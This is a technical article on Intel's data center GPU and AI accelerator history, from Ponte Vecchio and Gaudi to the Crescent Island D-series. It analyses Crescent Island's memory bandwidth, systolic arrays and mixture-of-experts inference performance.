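Allen and colleagues also measured the GPUs one at a time. The median chip multiplied matrices at about 420 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 854 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 29 trillion with 64-bit numbers. In theory, the chip could do 52 trillion 64-bit operations a second at its top clock speed of 1.6 GHz. Power is the likely reason for the gap, because Aurora's GPUs slow their clocks to stay within a limit of 500 watts each.

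Memory bandwidth also fell short of its peak. *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) gives a peak of 3.27 TB a second per GPU, but Allen and colleagues measured 2.1 TB a second in a standard test. At that rate, a Ponte Vecchio running Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per weight could generate at most 30 tokens a second for one user with a short text.

Before Aurora opened, its planners expected Ponte Vecchio to match AMD's MI250X on scientific programs and to beat Nvidia's A100. Allen and colleagues, who tracked the early programs for three years, believe it did. Many of them helped build Aurora, so they are not neutral, but they publish results for individual programs. They also ran 11 reference applications across most of Aurora, aiming to make each at least 50 times as fast as on an older 20-petaflop machine. Nine met the goal, while an image-recognition model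 reached 42 times and Nekbone, a fluid-dynamics program limited by memory bandwidth, reached 22 times.

The comparison looks worse for Intel when it includes release dates and power use. The A100 came out in 2020 and the MI250X in 2021, and Nvidia had been selling the much faster H100 since 2022. On the TOP500 list, Frontier delivers 1.353 exaflops using 24.6 megawatts, while Aurora delivers 1.012 exaflops using 38.7 megawatts, so Frontier has about twice the performance per watt. These figures cover whole machines, including CPUs and networks, but GPUs use most of the power in both.

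### Rialto Bridge and Falcon Shores

Intel announced Ponte Vecchio's successor, Rialto Bridge, in May 2022. It was to have up to 160 Xe cores, which do the GPU's calculations, compared with 128 in Ponte Vecchio, and Intel promised samples for 2023. In March 2023 Intel canceled it, along with the next chip in the Flex line. Intel said it was moving to a new data center GPU every two years to match customers' expectations. The next was planned to be Falcon Shores, in 2025.

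Falcon Shores had already changed once by then. In early 2022, Intel had described it as combining x86 CPU and GPU tiles in one package, due in 2024. In 2023, Intel made it a GPU-only design. Jeff McVeigh, who ran the supercomputing group, said combining the two had been premature because AI was changing too quickly for Intel to fix the ratio of CPU to GPU in advance. Customers can change that ratio only when the CPUs and GPUs are separate chips.

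On January 30, 2025, Michelle Johnston Holthaus, then interim co-chief executive, told investors that Intel would use Falcon Shores only as an internal test chip. She cited industry feedback and said Intel would focus on a successor, Jaguar Shores, and on complete racks. The previous month, she had warned investors not to expect Falcon Shores to be wonderful. *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) confirms that Intel has not reversed the decision. As a result, Intel has not released a large data center GPU since Ponte Vecchio, which it stopped promoting for new systems in 2024.

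### Nervana and Gaudi

While its own engineers worked on Xeon Phi and Xe, Intel bought companies that designed chips only for AI. In 2016 it acquired Nervana, a San Diego start-up, for a reported $350 million or more. Nervana's first chip never went on general sale. In November 2019, Intel presented two newer Nervana chips, one for training and one for inference. A month later it bought Habana Labs, an Israeli competitor, for about $2 billion. By February 2020 it had stopped work on Nervana's training chip and begun to wind down the inference chip. Intel said it had listened to customers, and that Habana offered one architecture for both training and inference.

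Habana's Gaudi chip is not a GPU. It has a few very large matrix units, programmable cores for the remaining calculations, and built-in Ethernet ports, so customers can connect many Gaudis with ordinary network switches. Amazon began renting out the first version in 2021. Intel released Gaudi 2 in 2022 and Gaudi 3 in 2024. The figures in the table are the makers' specifications.

| Chip | Launched | HBM capacity | Peak bandwidth |
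|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 2022 | 96 GB | 2.45 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | 2023 | 128 GB | 3.3 TB/s |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 2024 | 128 GB | 3.7 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |

Gaudi 3 had more memory than the H100 and slightly more bandwidth. Intel asked $125,000 for a board with eight of them, which it estimated was about two-thirds of the price of comparable Nvidia boards. In April 2024 Gelsinger, who had returned as chief executive in 2021, forecast more than $500 million in Gaudi sales for the year. By comparison, Nvidia's data center business took in $30.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2024, or about $500 million every day and a half.

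Intel missed it anyway. On October 31, 2024, Gelsinger told investors that customers had adopted Gaudi more slowly than Intel expected, which he attributed to the transition from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and difficulty using the software. Holthaus added a third reason in January 2025, saying Intel had learned from Gaudi that customers want a complete rack, not just the chip. In October 2026, Peddie reported that Intel was still selling Gaudi 3 and supporting Gaudi 2 but had moved its AI plans to Xe GPUs.

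### Why did so many of them fail?

Late delivery is the most common explanation, and it fits Ponte Vecchio best, since a GPU roughly equal to an MI250X would have been competitive in 2021. Lateness also hurt Larrabee, Xeon Phi and, to a lesser extent, the first Arc cards. Intel's own factories caused much of the delay for Ponte Vecchio and Knights Hill, but they can't explain the problems with Arc or Gaudi, whose chips TSMC makes. The i740 wasn't late, but it sold badly because Intel had built it around a slow path to memory.

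Lateness was also only part of why Intel missed the AI boom. The Chip Letter argues that the end of Larrabee left Intel without a competitive GPU for the 2020s, but Intel launched Ponte Vecchio about six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Few AI companies bought it, although it had more memory than an H100 and they could not get enough of Nvidia's chips. Intel had designed it for a national laboratory, with expensive packaging and a lot of circuitry for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need and AI does not. Intel was also telling AI customers to buy Gaudi instead.

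That points to a second explanation, that Intel kept changing architectures and making its customers rewrite software. Someone who adopted each accelerator in turn would have written code for Xeon Phi's x86 cores, then for Nervana, then for Gaudi and finally for Xe. High-level programs can often move between such chips, but kernels, the small routines that do the heavy arithmetic, need rewriting and tuning for each one. This explanation is strongest for Nervana, which Intel dropped within months of presenting its new chips. Changing architectures probably hurt Gaudi 3 as well, because Intel had said in 2023 that Falcon Shores would replace both Gaudi and the Max Series, so buyers knew that Gaudi 3 was the last Gaudi chip.

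It fits Aurora's users less well. Allen and colleagues report that all the early projects aimed for code that would also run on AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs, mostly through software layers that translate one program for several kinds of chip. Scientists who must move to a new supercomputer every few years have good reason to write portable code. Nvidia also redesigns its hardware often, but code written in CUDA generally keeps working, so programmers can keep their code through a change of architecture if the software above it stays stable. Crescent Island belongs to the Xe family, so Intel can offer Ponte Vecchio and Arc programmers more continuity than it offered Gaudi programmers.

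Weak software is the explanation with the most support from Intel itself. The company partly blamed it for Larrabee's delay in 2009 and Gaudi's slow sales in 2024, and early Arc owners could see the problem. Forsyth replied that Larrabee ran hundreds of games. That shows the software worked, but it doesn't answer Piazza's complaint that the chip was too slow for the power it used. Ponte Vecchio is a partial exception. Sixteen of Aurora's 19 early science projects passed a readiness review, but they had years to prepare, and engineers at Argonne and Intel gave them much more help than an ordinary company gets when it buys a few servers.

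The effect of leadership changes is harder to judge, though some of the dates suggest a link. Intel canceled Larrabee's graphics card less than three months after Gelsinger left, and in the interview he agreed that his absence was part of the reason. Koduri left in March 2023, the same month Intel canceled Rialto Bridge, and Holthaus ended Falcon Shores as a product two months after Gelsinger's second departure. But each of these projects already had serious technical or commercial problems, and Intel replaced Nervana with Habana without changing its chief executive. New managers may simply have been more willing to stop projects that were already failing.

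Between 2021 and early 2025, Intel canceled Arctic Sound, Rialto Bridge and Falcon Shores, so even a customer who was happy with Ponte Vecchio had no successor to upgrade to. This matters because companies that buy data center GPUs spend months adapting their software and want to know that there will be another generation to run it on. Many of Intel's GPU cancellations were still arguably sensible. IEEE Computer Society's article calls the 2009 cancellation of Larrabee "a hard decision and a correct one", since the chip would have missed its targets for price, performance and power. Falcon Shores might have fared no better than Gaudi 3 if Intel had sold it.

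## How does Intel's new data center GPU work?

Intel announced Crescent Island on October 14, 2025, at the Global Summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an organization that publishes shared designs for data center equipment. Less than nine months earlier, Intel had given up on selling Falcon Shores. Intel (2025) promised an inference GPU for air-cooled servers, with the Xe3P architecture and 160 GB of LPDDR5X memory, and said customers would get samples in the second half of 2026. This first announcement did not include the core count, arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

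Those details came out over the next year. In June 2026, at the Computex trade show in Taipei, Intel raised the maximum memory to 480 GB and listed the card's power as 350 watts. In August, Mohan and Jiang described the architecture at Hot Chips, a conference where engineers present new processors. On October 12, at the next OCP summit, Intel renamed the chip the Intel GPU D-series and published its peak speed, 1.3 petaflops at FP8, and its memory bandwidth, 1.5 TB a second. The first product in the series is the D270, according to *Intel's GPU D-Series Arrives with Up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X* (Schroth, 2026).

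All of these are Intel's specifications, not measurements, and the 1.3 petaflops is a theoretical peak.

### From memory to the chip

The server first copies a model's weights into the card's LPDDR5X memory. How fast the chip can read them depends on the number of data connections between the chip and the memory, and on how many bits each connection carries per second. *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (Killian, 2026) lists 1,280 connections.

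Neither Intel's slides nor its October release gives the data rate, but the other two figures nearly determine it. Spread over 1,280 connections, 1.5 TB a second comes to about 9.4 gigabits a second for each. The usual top speeds for LPDDR5X are 8.5, 9.6 and 10.7 gigabits a second, and only 9.6 gives a total that rounds to 1.5 TB:

1,280 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,536 GB/s

The website VideoCardz had reported the same rate by June, judging by a headline linked in a reader comment on Kampman's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex*. The rate is therefore very likely right, although Intel has not confirmed it.

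Earlier bandwidth estimates were much lower. *PCB shots appear of Intel's Crescent Island*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a leaked photograph of the circuit board that shows places for 20 memory packages. Tom's Hardware assumed 640 connections, or 32 per package, and expected a bandwidth well under 1 TB a second. TechSpot estimated 684 GB a second. With 1,280 connections, each package has 64.

Intel is making up for Crescent Island's slow memory with a very wide bus. Intel's Arc Pro B70 workstation card uses GDDR6, the kind of memory found on many graphics cards, and gets 608 GB a second from 256 connections, according to Puget Systems' *Intel Arc Pro B70 32GB*. That is about 19 gigabits a second per connection. Crescent Island has five times as many connections, each carrying half as much.

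### Through the caches

The chip has 32 Xe cores, in four groups of eight that Intel calls slices. Each core contains eight matrix engines, which Intel calls XMX, and eight vector engines for other calculations. Each core also has 512 KB of first-level cache and 1 MB of registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units. All 32 cores share a 32 MB second-level cache.

Suppose the chip is processing a prompt of 4,096 tokens and has to multiply it by a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, both at FP8. The weights take up 67 MB, more than twice the size of the shared cache, and the numbers for the prompt take up another 34 MB. Software therefore has to split the work, and it might divide the result into blocks of 256 by 256 numbers and give each core one block at a time. To compute its block, a core needs a strip of 256 rows from the prompt and a strip of 256 columns from the weights, each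 about 2 MB.

At peak speed, the 32 cores would finish a round of 32 blocks in about 26 microseconds. If every core fetched both of its strips from memory, the chip would have to read 134 MB in that time. That is 5.1 TB a second, more than three times what the memory can supply.

But many of the cores need the same data. Blocks side by side in the result use the same rows of the prompt, and blocks one above another use the same weights. If the cores work on a group of blocks four high and eight wide, they need only 12 different strips instead of 64. These strips total 25 MB, which fits in the shared cache, and reading them from memory takes only about 0.95 TB a second. The cache then supplies each strip to every core that needs it, which is why Mohan and Jiang call the cache a "bandwidth filter".

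The cache saves reads only if several cores can use the same data. During decode for one user, the chip uses each weight only once per token, so the cache saves no reads of the weights.

Data moves from the shared cache into a core's own cache and then into its registers. The running totals for one block take up 256 KB, a quarter of the registers, if the software keeps them as 32-bit numbers. When a program runs out of registers, it has to move data out to the cache and back, which engineers call a spill, and the arithmetic units may have to wait. A core in the Arc B-series has 512 KB of registers, so the same totals would fill half of them. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* connects the larger registers and caches to Crescent Island's larger matrix engines, which need more data close by.

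### What is a systolic array?

Each number in the result is the sum of 8,192 products. For each product, an ordinary arithmetic unit would read two numbers and a running total from the registers, multiply the numbers, add the product to the total and write the total back. The reading and writing take time and can use more energy than the multiplication.

A systolic array is a grid of small units that multiply and add, with wires from each unit to its neighbor. In every clock cycle, a unit multiplies its two inputs, adds the product to a total it just received, and passes the new total on. This avoids most of the register traffic, because a total goes back to the registers only after it has crossed the whole grid. Other totals follow right behind it, so once the grid is full, every unit works in every cycle. The name comes from systole, the contraction of the heart, because data moves through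 the grid in regular beats.

The depth is the number of steps a running total passes through before it returns to the registers. Intel's previous two designs, Xe2 and Xe3, have a depth of 4, and Crescent Island has a depth of 16. In Intel's earlier engines, each step adds four products of 8-bit numbers to the total. If Crescent Island does the same, each trip through the steps adds 64 products instead of 16. A sum of 8,192 products then takes 128 trips instead of 512, with a quarter as many reads and writes of the running total.

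The deeper array should also be faster, since it has four times as many multipliers if its width has stayed the same. Published figures support this. Intel rates the Arc B580 gaming card at 233 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, or about 1.5 trillion for each of its 160 matrix engines. Crescent Island's 1.3 petaflops, divided among 256 engines, comes to 5.1 trillion each, or 3.5 times as much. An engine that did four times the work per cycle would reach that speed at a clock about an eighth slower than the B580's, or roughly 2.3 to 2.5 GHz. Intel hasn't published the clock speed, but that is a normal range for a GPU.

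A 16-step array takes longer to fill and empty than a shallower one, and it wastes work when a sum is short or doesn't divide evenly into trips. That could slow programs that use small or awkwardly sized matrices. Language models mostly multiply large matrices whose dimensions are multiples of 64, so they should lose little performance, at least in prefill. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia doesn't describe the inside of its tensor cores in this much detail, so a comparison isn't possible here.

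### Vector engines and number formats

Between matrix multiplications, a model applies other functions to its numbers, and the vector engines compute them. Llama 3 uses an S-shaped function called the sigmoid in every layer, and attention, the step that compares a token with earlier ones, needs exponentials. Crescent Island's vector engines have built-in support for the sigmoid and the related function tanh, and they can start up to three instructions of different kinds in the same cycle. These changes matter more on this chip than on Intel's earlier ones, because if the matrix engines run 3.5 times as fast and the vector engines don't speed up, the other functions take up a larger share of the total time.

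The Arc B-series supports 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit and 4-bit integers, among other formats. Crescent Island adds FP8, FP4 and the microscaling (MX) formats, an OCP standard in which 32 numbers share one scaling factor. In MXFP4, each number has 4 bits and can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. The shared factor is a power of two stored in 8 bits, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per number. If the factor is 1/128, for instance, a stored 4 stands for about 0.03.

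A GPU without hardware support for FP4 can still store weights in that format, but it has to convert them to a larger one before multiplying them. Intel's slides and October release give a peak speed only for FP8, so it isn't clear whether the GPU runs FP4 at the same speed or twice as fast.

FP64, the 64-bit format at the other end of the range, is mainly for customers who also run scientific simulations. Each Xe core can do 64 FP64 multiply-and-add operations per cycle, compared with eight in the B-series. At the clock speed estimated above, the whole chip would reach about 10 trillion operations a second, a fifth of Ponte Vecchio's theoretical peak.

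### Error correction and video

A stray particle or a weak memory cell occasionally causes a bit to flip from 0 to 1 or back. This rarely matters in a phone, but a server card with 480 GB holds 3.8 trillion bits and may run for years. A single flip in the wrong place can turn a small weight into a huge one without anyone noticing, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few extra bits with the data so that the chip can find and repair a flipped bit. LPDDR memory usually has no separate place for these extra bits, so many systems put them in ordinary memory, which uses some of the memory's capacity and bandwidth. Mohan and Jiang say that Crescent Island avoids both losses by sending the extra bits over "DMI". They don't define the term, but it presumably means the data mask inversion pins, which LPDDR memory has next to its data pins.

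The chip also checks its memory in the background for errors before they cause trouble, and it can stop using a faulty region or permanently replace it with a spare. If it finds an error it can't repair, it marks the data as "poisoned" so that programs don't treat it as correct. Its caches and computing blocks have their own error checks, and it can isolate a fault in a single Xe core. Cloud companies expect these features in a server chip, and Intel needed them even more because it chose phone memory.

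Crescent Island also has four video decoders and four encoders. The decoders expand compressed video from cameras and websites into the separate images that a model requires as input. They do this on the card, so the server doesn't have to send uncompressed video over PCIe. The encoders compress video that a model has generated.

These are among the few circuits left from a normal graphics card. TechSpot's *Intel confirms Crescent Island GPU will pack 32 Xe3P cores* (2026) reports that the chip has no hardware for 3D graphics or ray tracing, which simulates the paths of light. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* says only that "most or all" of the graphics-specific units are missing, and questions whether the chip is a true GPU. Intel calls it one because the cores come from its GPU family. In this respect Crescent Island is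 the reverse of Larrabee, which Intel presented as a graphics card but built from CPU cores.

### A 160 GB card and a 480 GB card

The card plugs into a standard PCIe slot and draws 350 watts, which is low enough for air cooling, so a company can put it in many of the servers it already has. The largest AI GPUs from Nvidia and AMD need liquid cooling. The card's 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection carries up to 64 GB a second in each direction, about a twenty-fourth of the speed of its own memory. A model therefore runs well only if its weights fit on the card.

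Intel's own card has 160 GB of memory, although many headlines gave the figure as 480 GB. According to a footnote on Mohan and Jiang's slides, the larger figure applies to cards from original design manufacturers (ODMs), which build equipment that other companies sell. If every card has 20 memory packages, each package holds 8 GB on Intel's card and 24 GB on the largest ODM card. Both cards would then have the same bandwidth. That fits Intel's single figure of 1.5 TB a second for the whole D-series, since a card with fewer packages would be slower.

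Intel also says that a single card supports models with up to 300 billion parameters (mostly weights), without saying which card it means. At 8 bits per weight, such a model takes up 300 GB, which is too much for Intel's own card but leaves 180 GB free for KV caches on the largest ODM card. At exactly 4 bits, the weights take up 150 GB and leave 10 GB free on Intel's card. MXFP4 adds scaling factors, which bring the total to 159 GB and leave almost no room for KV caches. In practice, the claim only makes sense for a card with more than 160 GB, unless the user processes only a few short texts.

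Intel also claims that eight cards can run a model with more than a trillion parameters, which is easier to achieve. Eight of Intel's own cards have 1,280 GB of memory in total. A trillion 8-bit weights take up 1,000 GB, which leaves 280 GB for caches.

### Connecting several cards

Crescent Island cards exchange data through a PCIe switch, a chip with many PCIe ports. The switch can send data from one card to another without passing it through the CPU. Several companies make such switches, and nearly every server has PCIe slots, so a customer can build an eight-card system from ordinary parts. But each card has only one PCIe connection, which also carries its traffic with the CPU and the network.

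Nvidia's large data center GPUs also have PCIe, but they connect to each other through a second set of links called NVLink. On the H100, NVLink carries 450 GB a second in each direction, seven times as much as Crescent Island's PCIe connection. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, doubles the H100's speed. Nvidia's switch chips can link up to 72 GPUs in one rack at full speed. Nvidia owns NVLink but lets selected partners use it, including Intel for its custom Xeon. However, Intel's slides list only PCIe for Crescent Island.

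The effect of the slower link depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, every card holds part of every matrix. All the cards work on the same token and have to add up their partial results twice in each layer. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds a few complete layers and passes its results to the next card.

Llama 3 70B would fit on one card, but splitting it across eight makes the arithmetic easy to follow. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, eight cards running at peak FP8 speed need 54 milliseconds for the calculations. With tensor parallelism and 16-bit results, each card also has to send about 18 GB to the others, which takes 290 milliseconds over PCIe but only 41 over the H100's NVLink. Software can send some results while the cards are calculating others, but over PCIe most of the delay would remain because the calculations take only 54 milliseconds.

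With pipeline parallelism, each card holds ten of the model's 80 layers and sends the next card only 66 MB, which takes about a millisecond over PCIe. The prompt has to go through all eight cards in turn, so its user waits about 440 milliseconds. Meanwhile, the other cards work on other people's prompts, so the system can still finish one about every 55 milliseconds.

PCIe is therefore good enough for a service with many users if the operator splits the model by layers. It is poorly suited to speeding up one person's long prompt across eight cards, where NVLink has an advantage. A fast link also helps with mixture-of-experts models if the operator puts the experts on different cards, because each token's data must travel to the chosen experts and back.

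### How it differs from Arc

Mohan and Jiang compare Crescent Island with the chip in the Arc B580 and Arc Pro B60, which uses the Xe2 design.

| | Arc B-series chip (Xe2) | Crescent Island (Xe3P) |
|---|---|---|
| Xe cores | 20 | 32 |
| Depth of matrix engines | 4 | 16 |
| FP8, FP4 and MX formats | No | Yes |
| FP64 operations per core and cycle (each a multiply and an add) | 8 | 64 |
| Registers per core | 512 KB | 1 MB |
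| First-level cache per core | 256 KB | 512 KB |
| Shared cache | 18 MB | 32 MB |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR6 | Up to 480 GB LPDDR5X |

The GPU's arithmetic speed is more than five times the B580's, but it has only 60% more cores, so most of the added speed comes from its deeper matrix engines. Its shared cache is only 78% larger, so software will have to reuse data well to keep the engines busy.

TechSpot writes that Intel used the space it saved on graphics hardware to fit eight vector engines and eight matrix engines into each core. The B580's cores already have eight of each, so this can't be right. Intel more likely used the space for the deeper arrays and the larger registers and caches.

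The B70 is a closer match to Crescent Island than the chip in Intel's table. It has the same number of matrix engines, 256, and uses up to 230 watts. If its engines are as fast as the B580's, it can do about 370 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Crescent Island would then be about 3.5 times as fast. Crescent Island also has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and uses about 1.5 times the power. Intel's own version has five times the B70's 32 GB of memory. These are large improvements within one family of designs, but arithmetic speed increases more than bandwidth, so prefill should gain more than decode.

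### What has Intel not disclosed?

Intel has not said which manufacturing process it uses for Crescent Island, or whose factories make it. Killian (2026), in *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X*, noted in August that the process was still unknown. At Hot Chips, Intel (2026) presented three chips and credited them collectively to "Intel Foundry technologies", including the 18A family. But it named a process for only two of them, 18A-P for a new Xeon and 18A for a laptop processor. The October release doesn't name one for the D-series either.

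Intel has not said which foundry makes Crescent Island. Intel promotes its 18A process whenever it can, so its silence may mean that TSMC makes the chip, as it does the B580. This is weak evidence, because Intel could have other reasons for saying nothing. Until Intel names the foundry, nobody outside the company can tell whether Crescent Island fits the plan Tan agreed to in February to make Intel's GPUs in its own foundry.

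The slides and the release also leave out the chip's area, transistor count and cache speeds. Real programs will run below the published peaks, as they do on every GPU, but it is hard to predict by how much. On Ponte Vecchio, Allen and colleagues measured only about two-thirds of the theoretical memory bandwidth. Crescent Island uses a different kind of memory and may do better. If it also reached two-thirds, its 1.5 TB a second would be about 1 TB a second in practice.

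## Can a GPU with cheaper, slower memory run large models well?

Intel's case for the D-series is that recent AI models fill a lot of memory, but a chip reads only a small part of it for each token. At Hot Chips, Mohan and Jiang compared Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Kimi K2's weights fill 7.5 times as much memory as Llama 2 70B's, but the amount a chip must read to produce one token is smaller by a factor of 4.4. Mohan and Jiang conclude that capacity and bandwidth "have decoupled", so a buyer should care more about how much a card holds than about how fast it reads.

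The argument is strong for a single user and for long prompts, but much weaker when many people share a card, because their tokens together use most of the model.

### How much of the fall comes from smaller numbers?

Intel's two ratios are correct only if Llama 2 has 16-bit weights and Kimi K2 has 8-bit weights. Meta and Moonshot released the models in those formats, but an operator can also run Llama 2 at 8 bits.

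| | Weights in memory | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B at 16 bits | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Llama 2 70B at 8 bits | 70 GB | 70 GB |
| Kimi K2 at 8 bits | about 1,040 GB | about 32 GB |

With both models at 8 bits, the data read per token falls by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.4, so half of the improvement that Intel attributes to newer models comes from the number format. The memory capacity needed grows by a factor of about 15 instead of 7.5. Intel's main point still holds, because Llama 2 reads all of its weights for every token in either format, while Kimi K2 reads about 1/33 of its weights.

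The choice of Kimi K2 matters more, because the amount of data a chip must read per token varies widely between models. It ranges from 3 to 78 GB across the dozen or so mixture-of-experts models in Mohan and Jiang's chart. At 1.5 TB a second, the D-series could produce at most 500 tokens a second for a single user with the lightest of these models and 19 with the heaviest. The chart leaves out the KV cache, which the chip also has to read, so the real limits are lower.

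### One user

Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about the right size for a single large card. It has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion of them per token. At 8 bits it fills 235 GB, which fits on a 480 GB card but not on Intel's own 160 GB card. Decoding one token for one user means reading about 22 GB, so the ceiling is

1,500 ÷ 22 ≈ 68 tokens a second

A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, runs much more slowly. With 70 billion weights at 8 bits, it can generate at most about 21 tokens a second, even though it is less than a third of the size. This difference is the strongest evidence for Intel's design. A few years ago, a card with this much memory and this little bandwidth would have been very slow with any model large enough to need that memory.

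Owners of the 160 GB card can use 4-bit weights instead. In the MXFP4 format, Qwen3-235B fills about 125 GB and leaves 35 GB for caches. The maximum speed nearly doubles to 128 tokens a second, but the model loses some accuracy.

Kimi K2 needs three of the largest cards or seven of Intel's. Pipeline parallelism suits the slow PCIe links, but with it, extra cards add capacity without increasing speed for a single user, who gets at most about 47 tokens a second.

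Either speed is faster than people read. But a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, which takes two and a half minutes at 68 tokens a second. An agent that does this before every action would keep its user waiting for hours on a long job. Intel lists robotics and other "latency-sensitive workloads" among the chip's target applications, and the small models at the light end of the chart suit those better.

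### Many users

The D-series can do 1.3 petaflops and read 1.5 TB a second, so it needs to do about 870 operations per byte read to keep its arithmetic units busy. At two operations per 8-bit weight, it would have to use each weight for about 430 tokens per read. With a dense model, that means a batch of about 430 users, even before counting the time to read their caches.

With a mixture-of-experts model it takes far more, because each user's token goes to only a few experts. In Qwen3-235B, every layer has 128 experts and the router picks 8 of them. If the choices are independent, the share of experts that a batch of N tokens touches is

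1 − (1 − 8/128)^N

For 32 tokens this comes to 87%. Based on the model's published dimensions, about 227 billion of its weights are in experts and about 8 billion are in parts that every token uses. We can calculate the bandwidth limits from these counts. The table assumes 8-bit weights and texts short enough that the caches don't matter.

| Users | Share of experts touched | GB read per step | Tokens/s per user | Tokens/s in total |
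|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 22 | 68 | 68 |
| 8 | 40% | 100 | 15 | 120 |
| 32 | 87% | 206 | 7.3 | 233 |
| 128 | Nearly 100% | 235 | 6.4 | 817 |

The sparse model is faster than a dense 70-billion-weight model on the same card for one user, but slower for 32. With 32 users, the sparse model gives each one barely a tenth of its single-user speed. The dense model would still give each of them about 21 tokens a second, because the chip reads the same 70 GB for 32 users as for one.

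Real routers don't choose experts independently. Tokens from similar texts tend to go to the same experts, so a batch of programming questions would use fewer experts than the formula predicts. Developers also train their models to spread work evenly across experts, which has the opposite effect. The true speeds are probably somewhat higher than those in the table, but the pattern should be the same.

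All GPUs have this problem, but faster memory makes it tolerable. Nvidia's B300, with memory bandwidth of 8 TB a second, could give each of 32 users up to 39 tokens a second. The D-series slows down enough that a chatbot feels sluggish.

At the other extreme, the D-series would need about 4,600 users in a batch before arithmetic became the limit for this model. Once the weights are loaded, a 480 GB card has room for only about 550 tokens of cache for each of those users, so memory bandwidth will almost always limit decode on this card.

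### Can speculative decoding help?

Mohan and Jiang propose using the idle arithmetic capacity for speculative decoding. A small, fast draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model then checks them all in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt. The large model keeps the predictions before the first one that fails its test, replaces that one with its own token, and discards the rest. With the right test, the text has the same statistical properties as text generated by the large model alone. The draft model can also propose a tree, with alternative continuations at some points, which improves the chance that one branch is right.

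The gain depends on how many tokens the large model produces per pass. Mohan and Jiang give a range of 2.9 to 4.9 tokens for models with many small experts that check eight guesses at a time. Doubling the size of the tree of guesses doubles the computation but yields only 1.39 times as many tokens. These numbers come from published results for a collection of draft models by LMSYS, a research group that develops inference software. Nobody measured them on Crescent Island, though the number of correct guesses depends much more on the models and the text than on the chip.

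Mohan and Jiang don't report throughput, and for mixture-of-experts models it can't rise in proportion to the accepted tokens, because each guess goes to its own experts. By the formula above, checking eight guesses for one Qwen3-235B user uses 40% of the experts, so the chip reads 100 GB instead of 22 and each pass takes about 4.5 times as long. The user would get 44 tokens a second at 2.9 tokens per pass and 74 at 4.9, compared with 68 without speculation. A tree of four guesses would be faster because it uses fewer experts, giving roughly 52 to 89 tokens a second if Intel's factor of 1.39 applies.

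Anish Saxena and colleagues found the same problem on other GPUs in a 2025 paper, *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts*. The extra experts made each checking pass take two to three times as long, and speculation sometimes slowed a model by a factor of up to 1.5. They wrote software that measures whether speculation is speeding the model up and reduces or stops speculation when it isn't. This limited the worst slowdown to 5%.

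The result is very different with many users, because a batch of 32 already uses 87% of the experts. Checking eight guesses for each user therefore adds only about 14% to the data read from memory. The chip would then make 6.4 passes a second, and each user would get between 19 and 31 tokens a second instead of 7.3. The extra arithmetic would take less than 10 milliseconds of each 157-millisecond pass. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore the time the draft model needs. However, Zongle Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in *MoESD*, another 2025 paper. In their tests, mixture-of-experts models gained more than dense ones at medium batch sizes, with a speedup of up to 2.29 times on an older Qwen model. They also expect the useful range of batch sizes to widen as models use a smaller share of their experts.

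Intel's slide lists speculative decoding as a way to speed up decode in general. For sparse models, it seems to help more specifically with medium-sized batches, where the D-series would otherwise be slowest and where Intel arguably needs the help most. Intel also plans to run decode on SambaNova's chips instead.

### Holding long texts and reading them

A large memory can also hold more KV caches, and Mohan and Jiang list more simultaneous sessions and longer contexts among its benefits. With 8-bit numbers, Qwen3-235B needs about 0.1 MB of cache per token, so the 245 GB left over on the largest card is enough for 2.5 million tokens, or about 20 users with 128,000 tokens each. A B300, with 288 GB, would have room for four such users.

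If those 20 users were all active at once, each would get only three or four tokens a second, because reading the full 480 GB at each step takes 320 milliseconds. Speculative decoding would also help here, but only to about 9 to 15 tokens a second per user, because the chip would read each cache once per pass instead of once per token.

The extra capacity is more useful for sessions that are waiting. An agent may pause for a minute while a program runs, and a person may take ten minutes to reply. If the card drops the cache, it has to process the whole text again, which for 128,000 tokens would take this chip about 24 seconds at peak speed. Keeping the cache avoids that delay and uses no bandwidth until the session resumes.

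However, the server's main memory is a cheaper place to keep the cache. The cache for such a text is about 12 GB, and the server can copy it to the GPU over PCIe in about 0.2 seconds. Many inference programs already do this, and Intel promises support for it in its slides. A GPU with less memory can therefore also resume idle sessions quickly, as long as its server has plenty of main memory. Capacity on the card matters most for the weights, which the chip can't fetch over PCIe quickly enough.

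### Prefill

The chip's balance of computing speed and memory speed makes more sense in prefill. If a user sends Qwen3-235B a prompt of 32,000 tokens, such as a long contract or part of a program, the calculations take 2.3 seconds at peak FP8 speed, with about half of that spent comparing tokens with earlier ones. Reading the entire model from memory takes only 0.16 seconds, so HBM would make almost no difference.

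A short prompt of a few thousand tokens uses nearly all the experts but gives each one only a few hundred tokens to work on. For this model, arithmetic replaces memory speed as the limit at about 4,600 tokens. Operators can get past that point by processing several short prompts together, but the first user then has to wait a little.

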